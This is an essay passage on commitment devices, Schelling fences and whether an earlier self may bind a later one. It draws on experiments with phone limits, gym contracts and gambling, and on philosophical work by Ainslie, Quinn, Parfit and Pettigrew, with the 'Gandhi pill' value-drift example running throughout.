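A delay is much less of a burden than a locked account. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave some participants an app that let them set daily time limits for anything on their phones. They could change a limit at any time, but the change took effect only the next day, and in most cases they couldn't override the existing limit before then. The experiment had 1,933 participants, all American adults with Android phones, according to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026).

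In the group that could set limits, 78% of people set limits that restricted their use and were still using them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) than the control group on six especially tempting apps. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply making the feature available would have a smaller effect, because they recruited volunteers through online advertisements and walked them through setting the limits.

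A separate part of the experiment tested whether using the apps makes people want to use them more. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they still used the apps less than others did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

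Participants predicted this carry-over accurately but hardly acted on it. Someone who knows that using more today will lead him to use more next month should start cutting back as soon as he learns that a payment is coming. The participants who knew about the payment three weeks ahead cut back by about 12% of what the model predicts for a person who fully accounts for habit, and may not have cut back at all. Gandhi could make the same mistake, correctly forecasting how he will feel about the sixth pill but still choosing the first five as if he didn't know.

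Deadlines address the opposite problem, in which a later self fails to do something. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) models a person with one task to finish by a fixed date. The effort required varies unpredictably, and the reward comes later. A person with consistent preferences never wants an earlier deadline, because waiting gives the task a chance to get easier. A naive procrastinator doesn't want one either, because he believes his future self will act sensibly.

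Only a sophisticated procrastinator may set himself an earlier deadline, and Hyndman and Bisin's simulations suggest that he will usually set either an immediate deadline or none. Without an earlier deadline, he tends to do the task either at once or at the last moment. An immediate deadline makes him do it now, but if the task is too hard that day, he loses the chance to do it at all.

The experiments on deadlines conflict. According to Hyndman and Bisin, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found in 2002 that many people would set themselves binding deadlines and did better work with them. Bisin and Hyndman's own experiment confirmed the demand but found no improvement in performance, and another team found no benefit from deadlines. (The next section considers whether an outside bond can weaken a person's own self-control.)

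### Whether people want strong bonds

People restrict their future choices much less than one might expect if they foresaw their lapses. Nine in ten smokers turned down the deposit contract. In another study that John lists, only 5.5% of people accepted an offer to have their harvest earnings transferred automatically into a locked account. The phone limits were popular, but they were free and anyone could drop them with a day's notice. An economist might conclude that most people either don't expect to break their plans or don't mind if they do.

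One would also expect low demand from people who understand themselves and face an uncertain future. Strotz had made this point about flexibility, and it reappears in John's model, where a person who needs a large penalty may reasonably refuse it. On this view, it is surprising that so many people sign up. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Laibson reached a similar conclusion in 2015, and its own experiment suggests that some of the observed demand isn't a wish for commitment.

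Carrera and colleagues asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the condition, yet 64%, 49% and 32% did so, respectively. They then offered the reverse, $80 paid only if members went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% chose that condition. About half of the people who had bound themselves to go more had also bound themselves to go less.

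It is hard to see both choices as a plan for self-control. Carrera and colleagues attribute them partly to members misjudging what the offers were worth. The researchers also told some members how often they had visited the gym and that people at the gym tend to overestimate their future visits. This made those members more aware of their own inconsistency and reduced their demand for the contracts.

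The contracts increased exercise, and members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition made 3.5 extra visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose a contract lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average, because many missed the threshold and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. A payment for each visit produced the same amount of exercise with less waste. Gandhi's charge per pill has a similar advantage over a single forfeit, since it still gives him a reason to refuse each further pill.

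Allcott and colleagues reply that the error explanation fits their results less well. Their participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, rather than making a single choice about an unfamiliar contract, and those who used the limits more also reported more difficulty controlling their phone use. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature. In a study of drinkers included in John's survey of other experiments, 49% chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice was free, and 32% still did when it cost them money. Errors can explain some of these choices, but people making random mistakes would presumably be less willing to pay for them.

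This means that being drawn to a bond is poor evidence that Gandhi needs one, or that he has chosen the right size. It doesn't settle whether he should bind himself, because the fact that few other people want a strong bond has no bearing on what his later selves will do.

### Limits on gambling and investing

Gamblers and traders come closest to Gandhi's position. They face a series of steps, plan where to stop, and may not want to stop when they get there. The economist Nicholas Barberis modelled such a gambler in 2012. *Optimal exit time from casino gambling* (Hu, 2016) describes the model, in which the gambler can play at most five rounds. He judges his winnings by prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people exaggerate small probabilities.

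Suppose a gambler has an even chance of winning or losing $10 in each of up to five rounds, and he plans to keep playing while he is winning and leave at the first loss. He can lose no more than $10, and he has one chance in 32 of winning $50. The bets are fair, but the plan attracts him because he exaggerates his chance of winning the $50. After four wins, though, that chance is even, so he no longer exaggerates it, and he would rather leave with $40. If he loses the first round, he would rather keep playing in the hope of breaking even. In many versions of the model, a naive gambler who enters planning to stop after losses ends up stopping after gains, according to He, Hu and colleagues.

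A gambler who foresees this carries out his original plan if he can bind himself to it, and otherwise never enters. How likely the big win looks to him changes during the evening, but his tastes don't, so this isn't value drift.

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found the same reversal outside the model. They compared the plans of traders at a brokerage with what the traders later did, and also ran experiments. People accepted risk because they planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but they then took their gains early and chased their losses. A 2020 draft gives the size of the trading data as 190,000 and the number of people in two experiments as 940.

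They also found that more people took the risk when they could commit to their initial plan. A bond therefore draws in some people who would otherwise have stayed out, as well as restraining those who would have started anyway. If the bond then fails, the people it drew in are worse off for having been offered it. A trader who relies on an instruction to sell once losses reach a set amount, but can cancel it with a click, is in this position.

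A bond could also leave Gandhi worse off if his later selves were naive. Without one, he would refuse the first pill. With a bond to stop at five pills, starting is worth 2.5 if the bond holds and −900, before the forfeit, if it fails. He should therefore start only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 360. In John's experiment, more than half of the bonds failed. With only ten pills on offer, he would lose only the forfeit if the bond failed.

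### When the wish to break the limit lasts

Nearly all the people in these experiments were struggling with temptation. Most of the smokers who signed up said they wanted to quit, and the savers had a purchase in mind. Their bonds had to hold only until the craving passed or the school fees fell due, and the contracts lasted months. But after five pills, Gandhi will still want the sixth next year, so if his friend gives back his possessions after six months, Gandhi will take the pill right away.

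A delay is therefore of little use against drift. A day's wait helps someone who will agree with the limit again the next day, but someone whose values have changed can ask to lift the limit and wait out the delay. The wait also gives them time to look for loopholes. Ashraf and colleagues saw no clients borrow money for five minutes to unlock an account, but those clients had opened the accounts because they wanted to save. Someone who no longer cared about saving would have more reason to try it.

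Whether an agent expects temptation or drift, the penalty must exceed what the later self expects to gain, and the agent has to set it in advance. The right size is harder to guess for drift, because the agent has no earlier episodes to go by. Even many earlier episodes may not teach a person enough. John points out that someone can know from experience that she doesn't save on her own and still have no idea how she will behave under a penalty.

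How long the bond must keep getting stronger depends on what causes the drift. While Gandhi's limit holds, he takes no more pills and his values don't change, so a forfeit that is large enough on the first day stays large enough. With habits, the desire to break a limit may even weaken once the limit has held for a while. The phone users kept part of their reduction in use after the payments ended, and some of the smokers who passed the surprise test had no money at stake by then.

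When values change with age, however, the penalty has to be set for the oldest self who will still have the choice. The woman of forty who plans to give her savings to charity at seventy will by then value a boat at 7 and the gift at 5, so a penalty worth just over 2 to her at that age would hold her to the gift. If she puts off the decision until seventy-five and has come to value the gift at only 3, the penalty must exceed 4. Her values will have shifted over those years whether or not she kept to the plan. She could also choose an immediate deadline, as Hyndman and Bisin's procrastinator often does. Giving the money away at forty would prevent any later self from spending it on a boat, but it would also prevent her from spending it on a nurse if she falls ill.

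## Binding by rule or resolve alone

An outside bond takes effort to arrange, and someone has to enforce it. More often, people just tell themselves where they will stop, and sometimes they do stop there. They may stop because they fear what would follow if they went further, or only because they had decided to.

### Midnight or all night

In Alexander's example, someone playing on his computer plans to stop at midnight but is still playing at sunrise. Suppose he gives half weight to everything after the next ten minutes. Ten minutes of play is worth 8 to him at the time, and for each ten minutes he plays past midnight, he loses sleep worth 10 to him the next day. In the afternoon he halves both values, so he counts each ten minutes past midnight as 4 − 5, a loss of 1, and plans to stop at midnight. At midnight he halves only the value of the sleep, so the next ten minutes count as 8 − 5,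 a gain of 3. He wants to play until 12:10 and then stop, but at 12:10 he wants another ten minutes for the same reason.

If he compares stopping at midnight only with stopping at 12:10, he will choose 12:10. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he instead compare it with what will probably happen if he doesn't stop at midnight, which is that he plays all night. Playing until 6 a.m. would gain him 3 for the first ten minutes and lose him 1 for each of the other 35 ten-minute stretches, a total of −32. Even a 9% chance of playing all night is enough to make him turn off the computer at midnight, if he would otherwise stop at 12:10.

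The comparison is realistic only if passing midnight makes a long night more likely, which is why a conspicuous boundary works better than an arbitrary one. Once he has passed midnight, 12:10 is no better a time to stop than 12:20, and he has just ignored a clearer limit. Alexander thinks that someone who first considers the problem at 12:01 might hold himself to 12:10 if he is especially good at keeping such commitments. He would probably find it easier to stop at the end of a turn.

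Whether a boundary holds also depends on where the next natural stopping place is. If the player sees half past twelve as another natural place to stop, he can play three more stretches for a gain of 3 − 2 = 1, so he crosses midnight. If the next natural place is one o'clock, he would play six stretches for 3 − 5 = −2, so he stops at midnight. Gandhi has the same difficulty under Alexander's five-point rule if 90% looks as natural a place to stop as 95%. A fence at 95% holds only if Gandhi, on reaching it, expects that he would lose at least six more points by crossing it.

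A fence at five pills holds Gandhi only if he underestimates his own later restraint. In the pill model with d = 0.07, once he has taken five pills he values ending at 100 at −550, so he would refuse the sixth if he believed it led there. But if he foresees that he would stop at seven, he takes two more.

Fences can also work between separate people. Alexander imagines a country that is 49% atheist, with 51 small religions of 1% each. The atheists ban the Taoists, then the Sikhs, then the Jains, and each time the other believers let it happen. After three bans, the remaining believers make up 48% of the country and the atheists outnumber them. The believers would have done better to defend every religion from the start, a line each of them could have thought of without meeting. A fence can include an exception if people are used to it. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust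 denial for years without much alarm, presumably because this exception to free speech is traditional.

### Single choices as precedents

The player's fence works because he treats one decision as if it settled many. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (1999) bases his account of willpower on this. He argues that people discount the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gradually. Suppose a man divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it comes. Each evening he can have a drink worth 5 at once or a clear head worth 8 the next day. Tonight the drink counts as 5 and the clear head as 4, so he drinks. If he thinks that tonight's choice will settle this evening and the next four, he compares five drinks, worth 11.4 in total, with five clear mornings, worth 11.6, and stays sober. With a constant discount rate, grouping the evenings would make no difference,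 because the drink would outweigh the clear head by the same proportion on each of them.

Experiments give some support to grouping choices into a series. According to Ainslie, even pigeons choose a larger, later reward more often when the choice is part of a series. But the gain in capacity to wait was small, usually less than double, both in the pigeons and in similar work with children. Ainslie doubts that grouping alone is enough, since anyone can find a reason to treat tonight as an exception. The drinker's favorite option, which he values at 12.6, is to drink tonight and stay sober on the other four evenings. To resist, he has to see tonight as a test case and expect that if he drinks now, he will drink on every similar evening.

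Such a rule is easier to keep when a lapse is easy to recognise. Someone giving up heroin has a clear line between some and none, but a dieter has to make judgment calls at every meal and can ruin the diet without ever clearly breaking it. Ainslie supports this with experiments by Richard Herrnstein and colleagues, in which people repeatedly chose between two sums of money. When taking the larger sum made later sums smaller, most people soon learned to take the smaller sum. When it instead made them wait longer between choices, in a game of fixed length, they tended to keep taking the larger sum until Herrnstein pointed out the delay.

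Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered an explanation in 2004 for why one drink tonight should make further drinks more likely. *Goal-Setting and Self-Control* (Hsiaw, 2014) describes their model as one in which personal rules enforce themselves through a person's reputation with himself. People are unsure how strong their will is and treat their own conduct as evidence. If the computer player thinks there is an even chance that he can stop when he means to, playing past midnight lowers his estimate. At 12:10 he then sees less point in trying to stop, so he is more likely to play long into the night. This gives him a reason to stop at midnight even though nobody else will know.

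One reader of Alexander's post went further and proposed that Gandhi treat the whole slope as a single decision. Gandhi can foresee that the man at 95% will make a similar trade, and so will the man at 90%, so deciding to take one step is deciding to go all the way. The reader called the link between these choices "acausal", meaning that the same reasoning produces them all, whether or not one causes another. A second reader replied that the link is ordinary causation, because taking the pills turns Gandhi into the man at 95%, who then takes more.

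The reply matters because a causal chain can be broken. The first pill leads to the hundredth only if every Gandhi along the way wants the next pill and can take it. If a forfeit or a stable point will stop him at five, taking the first pill doesn't mean taking all hundred, and he would give up a gain of 2.5 by refusing it. If nothing will stop him, the first reader's advice is right, as is the familiar warning to alcoholics that there is no such thing as just one drink.

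These rules depend on fear of what a lapse would lead to, so making a lapse less dangerous can weaken them. In a 2015 paper on poverty and self-control, the economists Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Şevin Yeltekin argued that an outside bond can do this to a saver, because someone whose savings are partly locked away has less to fear from a spending spree. Similarly, suppose the computer player installs a timer that shuts the game down at 12:30, as insurance against playing all night. He can now play past midnight for a gain of 1, so he does so every night. By his afternoon values he loses 3 each time, whereas fear alone would have stopped him at midnight. The safest setting for the timer is midnight, but one o'clock would also avoid this harm, because playing until then still looks worse to him than stopping at midnight.

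### Goals

A person who misses a private goal may suffer nothing but disappointment. Hsiaw examined whether that could be enough to change when someone stops. In her model, as in Grenadier and Wang's, a person can pay a cost I at any time to cash in a project of changing value, and extra weight on the present tends to make him act too early. If he stops when the project is worth x, his satisfaction is

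x − I + η · (x − I − r).

Here r is the net payoff that his previous self set as a goal, and η measures how much he cares about falling short of the goal or beating it. If his goals have to be realistic, he stops when the project's value reaches

γ / (γ − 1 − η) · I,

where γ is larger the more impulsive he is.

Suppose the cost is 100, and γ is 3 for this person but would be 2 if he gave no extra weight to the present. Without a goal, he stops at 150, although it would be best to wait for 200. If η is 0.5, he waits for 200. If η is 1, he waits for 300, which is no better than stopping at 150 by the standards he would choose in advance. For a person without a self-control problem, caring about a goal only does harm.

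In this model, the prospect of disappointment keeps the person waiting, but he always meets his goal and so never feels it. The goal works only if he can't change it when he comes to stop, though Hsiaw shows that it can still help if he is likely enough to judge himself by the goal he set earlier. Gandhi would find that condition hard to meet, because after five pills he would rather have a goal of eight. His problem also differs from the one in the model, since he stops too late rather than too early. Hsiaw cites extensive evidence that non-binding goals increase effort and persistence, which is encouraging for people who still want what they set out to achieve.

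### What rules cost

Rules that depend on clear lines tend to be rigid. "Eat what you will be glad of later" would be an excellent rule if anyone could enforce it, but people can tell much more easily whether they have kept to a strict diet. Ainslie argues that this can lead people to protect a second-best aim. He borrows Jon Elster's example of a man who diets out of vanity but wishes he were less vain. The man makes a rule about his diet rather than his vanity because slices of cake are easier to count than acts of vanity. Ainslie sees anorexia and miserliness as extreme cases, in which a person follows a clear rule at the expense of what they would value most in the long run.

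A fence can also outlast its purpose. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a 2019 forum post, recommends fences for values that are hard to measure or slow to show results. Its author stops work when it is time to collect his children, because missing one dinner seems to matter little even though the habit of family dinners matters a lot. He advises against fences where circumstances change quickly, since people may end up defending a rule with "this is what I do". One reader's solution was to change a rule if necessary and then follow the new one, but never to break a rule. This guards against a momentary impulse, because the person has to say what the new rule is and whether they would like the results. It is little help against drift, since someone whose values have drifted would be happy to write a new rule.

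The other danger is collapse after a single lapse. People who take a lapse as evidence that their will is weak may stop trying. An alcoholic, for example, may keep to his rule until he has one drink, then conclude that he has lost control and go on a binge. Ainslie thinks people often limit the damage by treating the occasion as an exception, such as smoking after meals. The exception protects the rule everywhere else, but they stop resisting in that situation. He calls it a "lapse district", after the areas where Victorian cities tolerated the vice they couldn't suppress. People may also avoid noticing lapses to keep their confidence, which is one way money can disappear despite a strict budget.

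Ainslie supports this mainly with clinical observation and theory, though he cites earlier work on loss of control in drinking and dieting. A binge after a first drink doesn't show that breaking the rule caused it, because alcohol itself might increase the desire for more, just as a first piece of chocolate may have made Chesterley's dieters want more chocolate. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving some people alcohol without their knowledge and leading others to believe they had drunk alcohol when they hadn't.

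If lapses do lead to collapse, adding a second fence can work better than relying on one with the worst consequences behind it. The computer player could plan to stop at midnight and, if that fails, at one o'clock. The prospect of playing until one is still bad enough to stop him at midnight. If he gets distracted and misses midnight anyway, he loses 6 by his afternoon values, instead of the 36 he would lose by playing until dawn. The second fence has to be late enough that, at midnight, he would rather stop than play until then.

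### The self-torturer's plan

A rule backed by fear works only if the person has something to fear, but the self-torturer never has anything to fear from one more step. In Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, each step up the dial earns him $10,000 and makes no difference he can feel. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes the further detail that he may try different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to where it was, so he can find out exactly what he is heading for. At setting 1,000, he would gladly give back all $10 million to be free of the pain.

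Quinn proposes that the man choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. He can find one by comparing settings far enough apart for him to feel the difference. In a version by the philosopher Erik Carlson, which White describes, the man compares settings 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300, with the money it brings, to every lower setting on the list, but likes 350 less than some earlier one, he should plan to stop at 300.

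When he reaches 300, he will prefer 301, just as he preferred the next step at every earlier point. Quinn holds that the plan "still binds" if it was reasonable and correctly anticipated everything, including what the man would want at 300. Only new information would justify changing it.

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) reports Duncan MacIntosh's view that someone with the man's preferences rationally should go all the way to 1,000. MacIntosh denies that any move is a mistake, because at each setting the man would be better off moving up one step than staying. Andreou rejects this view, as the man presumably would too once he was in agony.

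White has a different objection to Quinn's solution. If the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in good time, and ends up at 1,000, he has broken no plan but has clearly gone wrong. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman explain this by saying that his goal, a life without too much pain, is vague. No single step defeats it, so the irrationality lies in the whole series of choices and not in any one of them. White replies that this gives the man too little guidance about when to stop.

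White's own rule allows the man to take the next step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. He shouldn't go from 399 to 400 if he would have been foolish to plan on reaching 400. The rule applies only when he could have foreseen the situation and nothing unexpected has happened since.

This seems to go against the usual advice to ignore the past. White defends it with the example of a promise. Suppose you promised to buy milk on the way home, and the nearest shop is closed. If it closed early, you needn't go out of your way. If it closed because you stopped at a pub, you should walk to the late-night shop, even though the walk is the same length in both cases. You are responsible for the whole evening, including the pub stop that made the promise harder to keep. Similarly, the self-torturer is responsible for going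 from 0 to 400, not just for the last imperceptible step.

### Whether rationality permits resolve

Philosophers have given several reasons for keeping to a plan one would now prefer to drop. Bratman held that intentions are naturally stable and, as *The Normative Power of Resolutions* puts it, resist reconsideration. White reports that Bratman also argued that abandoning a plan is irrational if one can foresee regretting it. The self-torturer should expect such regret, because keeping to his plan is his best chance of avoiding unbearable pain.

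According to Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Richard Holton holds in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" as well as by overpowering it. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may come to believe that one more would do no harm. Holton therefore thinks the smoker's resolution combines an intention not to smoke with a second intention to protect the first from such changes of mind. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar doubt, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid.

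McClennen's argument is closer to a bargain between selves. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains it with a case much like Pettigrew's five minutes on social media. Someone wants to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break, but will then want a second. If she foresees this and lacks the resolve to stop at one, she watches none. She prefers one episode to none before, during and after the temptation, so resolve leaves every self better off than foresight alone would.

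Gauthier applies a similar test to assurances. Two farmers would each gain by helping the other with the harvest, but the one whose crop ripens first has no reason to return the favour afterwards. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help. If the first can give an assurance that he means to keep, both do better. On Gauthier's test, he should then keep his word, because doing so leaves him no worse off than if he had never given it. The viewer's resolution also passes this test, because without it she would have watched nothing, and even while tempted she prefers one episode to none.

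Thoma claims that both arguments fail if rationality means doing well by the preferences one has when one acts. The farmer has the same preferences throughout, so he can use them to judge whether keeping assurances is a good policy. The viewer's preferences change after the first episode, and the best policy by her new ones is to make the resolution and break it just this once. In a 1997 paper, Gauthier tried to base resolve on the fact that a tempted person often still wants to resist similar temptations in future. Thoma answers that the viewer can want that and still prefer to make an exception today.

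The bargain between selves fails for a different reason. If the selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the deal and owes nothing for a favour she didn't ask for. If they are one person, she has changed her mind and no longer wants what the bargain promised her, just as a farmer's neighbour might no longer want the help he was promised. The farmer wouldn't force it on him.

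Thoma suggests that the viewer's deeper aims may never have changed, and that temptation confused her about them. If so, she should stop after one episode because that is what she really wants, and this explanation requires no special theory of resolve. But an earlier plan doesn't always reflect a person's deeper aims better than a later choice does. Thoma mentions Andreou's example of a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour, when she may have a better idea of what matters to her.

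### When the later self no longer shares the plan's values

The television viewer will agree with her plan again by the evening, and the self-torturer always prefers setting 300 to setting 1,000. But a Gandhi who has taken five pills has come to care less about harm. If that change is more than confusion, he has no deeper wish to stop at five that a resolution could help him act on.

Gandhi can still fear a slide after his values have drifted somewhat, because he only has to dislike where it ends. In the pill model with d = 0.07, he still values ending at 100 pills at −60 after taking 12. After 13, he thinks ending there is slightly worse than stopping, and after 14 he prefers it to stopping. A fence that relies on this fear therefore has to be set after only a small number of pills.

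Treating choices as precedents is more fragile. The drinker in Ainslie's case resisted when he saw five evenings at stake, because he valued a clear morning at 8 and a drink at 5. If he comes to value the morning at only 6, he needs to see 220 evenings at stake to resist. If he values it at 5, no number of evenings is enough. Grouping choices helps him act on a value he holds but discounts too steeply, so it can't replace a value he has lost.

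Arguments from regret and from corrupted judgment also fail here. A man who has taken every pill values the result at 100 and regrets nothing, and his judgment won't later clear the way a smoker's does when the craving passes. Holton's kind of resolution might still stop him for a while, since a person who refuses to reopen a question may not notice that his answer has changed. But it would have to keep him from thinking about the sixth pill for the rest of his life.

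Whether the bargain between selves benefits all of them depends on what Gandhi would do without it. Suppose that without resolve, taking the first pill would lead him to slide to 100, so he refuses it. A resolution to stop at five then makes every self up to that point better off. Even the man at five values his position at 3.4, compared with 0 if he had refused the first pill. But if foresight alone would have stopped him at seven, the man at five would have valued that outcome at 3.8, so the resolution leaves him worse off and McClennen's argument no longer applies. Thoma's objection remains even in the first case, because the man at five already has his $5 million and, by his present values, would do better to keep it and break the resolution.

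Quinn's principle and White's rule both need a standard for what counts as a reasonable plan. By the original Gandhi's standard, both seem to rule out a sixth pill, since he foresaw exactly what he would want after five and would have been wrong to plan on six when he could have five. But after five pills, he would call a plan to take eight reasonable, whereas the self-torturer can supply the standard from preferences he still has. White doesn't discuss changed values. His example of the milk could be extended to say that Gandhi can't use his weaker concern about harm as an excuse, since he brought it on himself by taking the pills. That might justify blaming him, but blame may not deter a man who doesn't mind the harm. The argument also wouldn't apply to someone whose values changed with age.

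Thoma allows one exception, when a person's underlying desires leave open which of two rankings to adopt. If both rankings stay acceptable throughout, the person has a reason to pick one and keep it, since switching could lead to a result that is worse by both. Both could stay acceptable if the desires shift only slightly. After one or two pills, Gandhi might find the old limit as defensible as a new one and keep to it to avoid such a result. Thoma thinks that only some real cases fit this description, if it is coherent at all.

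A fence may hold without preserving the values behind it. A reader of *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* objected that a fence reinforces the position a person's present values favour, but not the values themselves. A person might attend the same weekly meeting for years after ceasing to care about its purpose. The fence then hides the drift and makes the later self suffer for nothing. Another reader replied that people build virtues by practising them, so keeping to a fence does strengthen the values. The objector agreed that this happens but thought coercion was the larger effect. For Gandhi, the fence does prevent further drift, because his values change only when he takes a pill. When values change with age, whether a fence prevents drift depends on whether practice can maintain the values, and neither reader offered evidence that it can or cannot.

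A resolution may last longest if it rests on a value that the drift doesn't change, such as Gandhi's attachment to keeping his word. With d = 0.07, going on to eight pills is worth about $470,000 to him once he has taken five. If breaking his resolution would trouble him more than losing that sum, he will stop at five, even though he no longer sees anything wrong with taking the sixth.

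## Deciding whether the earlier self may bind the later one

Taking all 100 pills is worth −900 by the original Gandhi's values and 100 by the values of the man who has taken them. The calculations so far used the original's figures, which is the right way to find out how he can get what he wants. But they don't show that his wants should decide how a later man lives.

### The nobleman's promise

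Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self".

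In middle age, he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife could plausibly believe that she is still bound. This needs an argument, because most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him, whatever the promise said. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The familiar exceptions involve clouded judgment. A friend who has promised not to give a smoker cigarettes can refuse when he begs for one, and Odysseus's crew can leave him tied up. But the husband is thinking clearly. If his wife is still bound, Parfit argues, it must be because she made her promise to someone who, in a sense, no longer exists, much as a person can be bound by a promise to a man, now dead, to help his children.

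This relies on Parfit's view of personal identity, on which a person's survival consists largely of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. The links can be many or few, so a man of fifty may be only weakly connected to himself at twenty. Parfit thinks it plausible that weak connections reduce both the force of old commitments and the punishment a person deserves for old crimes. He says in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), which contains an earlier version of the case, that his view of identity makes such claims more plausible without entailing them. He also doesn't think that people can escape their obligations by announcing that they have a new self, as a man might try to do by blaming his past self for a bank robbery he committed that morning.

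Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument also counts against the young man. If the husband is a different self, he can't release his wife from a promise she made to the young man, but the young man also can't give away land that a different self will inherit. If they are the same self, the older man may change his mind.

Beck also points out that twenty years will have weakened the wife's own links to the woman who made the promise, and perhaps her obligation too. If her husband's change counts as a death, she may be his widow, with no say over a document that requires his wife's consent. More realistically, both have partly changed, so he keeps some power to release her and she keeps some obligation to refuse. Beck sees no way to tell which is greater.

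A weaker form of Parfit's conclusion could still hold. The wife might owe some loyalty to what the young man cared about, even if he and her husband are the same person, and she would have to weigh this against what her husband wants now. But readers may also find the case persuasive partly because they want the peasants to have the land. Suppose a young reactionary signs a document that keeps the land from the peasants forever, in case he becomes a socialist, and has his wife make the same promise. Few people would want her to hold him to it.

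Gandhi's friend, who will destroy Gandhi's possessions if Gandhi takes a sixth pill, is in much the same position as the wife. After five pills, Gandhi cares less about harm, but he has the same memories, plans and affections as before, so he is hardly a new self on Parfit's account, and his judgment is clear. By the ordinary rule, he can ask for his possessions back. Parfit's argument would apply better to a man who had lost all concern about harm, but such a man would already be far past the limit. The argument therefore fits a sudden conversion better than the early stages of a gradual change, when a bond could still help.

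### What the later self can say in reply

The later self has to live with the result. The middle-aged nobleman goes without the estate that his younger self was glad to give away. Jon Elster, whose work on Odysseus helped make precommitment a standard topic in philosophy and the social sciences, at first treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had come to think that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their rivals or later generations. He still thought that individuals could bind themselves. But the more distinct a person's successive selves are, the more the young nobleman resembles a politician who restricts his successors.

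The later self may also have better values. Few twenty-year-olds would want to live by what they cared about at twelve, and at forty they may think the same about what they cared about at twenty. A woman who vowed as a teenager, for religious reasons, to abstain from sex until marriage seems to have no reason to keep the vow if she loses her faith. Someone who expects to become more selfish with age could answer that this change is different because they already regard it as a decline. They may expect to go on believing that they should help others but find it harder to act on that belief, in which case binding themselves serves a value that both selves hold.

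In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. A student might take a music course because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet say what is good about it, but if she only wanted a good grade or something to talk about at parties, she wouldn't be trying to value the music itself. She expects her later self to understand her reasons better than she does. Binding herself to her present tastes would defeat her purpose, though a commitment not to drop the course might help.

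Gandhi isn't an aspirant, because he takes the pills for the money and has no wish to learn what a less peaceful man knows. But this distinction depends on what the agent is trying to do, and many people change without trying to. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) used the term "big decisions" for choices that transform a person and are hard to undo. She also described drifting, in which people make such a change through a series of small steps without ever deciding on it as a whole. A couple might move in together, get a dog and buy a house, and find that they have settled the question of marriage, though nothing ever prompted them to ask whether they wanted to become the people they now are.

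One of her examples is a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in the same way, but he was happy. His earlier self would have hated the result, so each self approves of the life that suits the values it already has.

This makes later approval weak evidence that a change was good. Pettigrew discusses a problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A common test of a nudge is whether the people affected approve of it. But if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve afterwards only because of that change. Gandhi's contentment after 100 pills is evidence of what the pills do, but not of whether he should have taken them. The original Gandhi's horror has the same limitation, because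 it comes from the values in dispute.

### Giving each self a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person making a choice when their values will change should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves. They should then choose by a weighted average of those selves' values.

The woman of forty who plans to leave her savings to charity at seventy shows how this would work. She values the gift at 10 and a boat at 6, and will later value them at 5 and 7. If w is the weight on her younger self, with the rest going to the older one, the averages are

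gift: 10w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 5w

boat: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w.

The gift scores higher than the boat if w is more than one third. With equal weights, the gift scores 7.5 and the boat 6.5, so she would be justified in binding herself to the gift. This is because her younger self prefers the gift by 4 points, while her older self prefers the boat by only 2.

But this requires a common scale for the two selves. If a point at seventy is worth three times as much as a point at forty, the older self's values become 15 and 21, and with equal weights the boat wins by 13.5 to 12.5. Economists have long struggled to compare how strongly different people want things. A woman comparing herself at two ages has some advantages, since at seventy she will remember being forty, but she has to make the comparison before she reaches seventy.

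The choice of weights also matters. Someone could give less weight to selves with whom they have few of Parfit's connections, or more weight to selves who will live longer with the result. With the pills, however, the original Gandhi's view keeps a lot of influence even under extreme weights. If he and the man who has taken all 100 pills have equal weight, the total is highest at ten pills. The weighted average would favor taking all 100 only if the original's weight were below about 5%, because the later man gains one unit from each extra pill while the original loses many.

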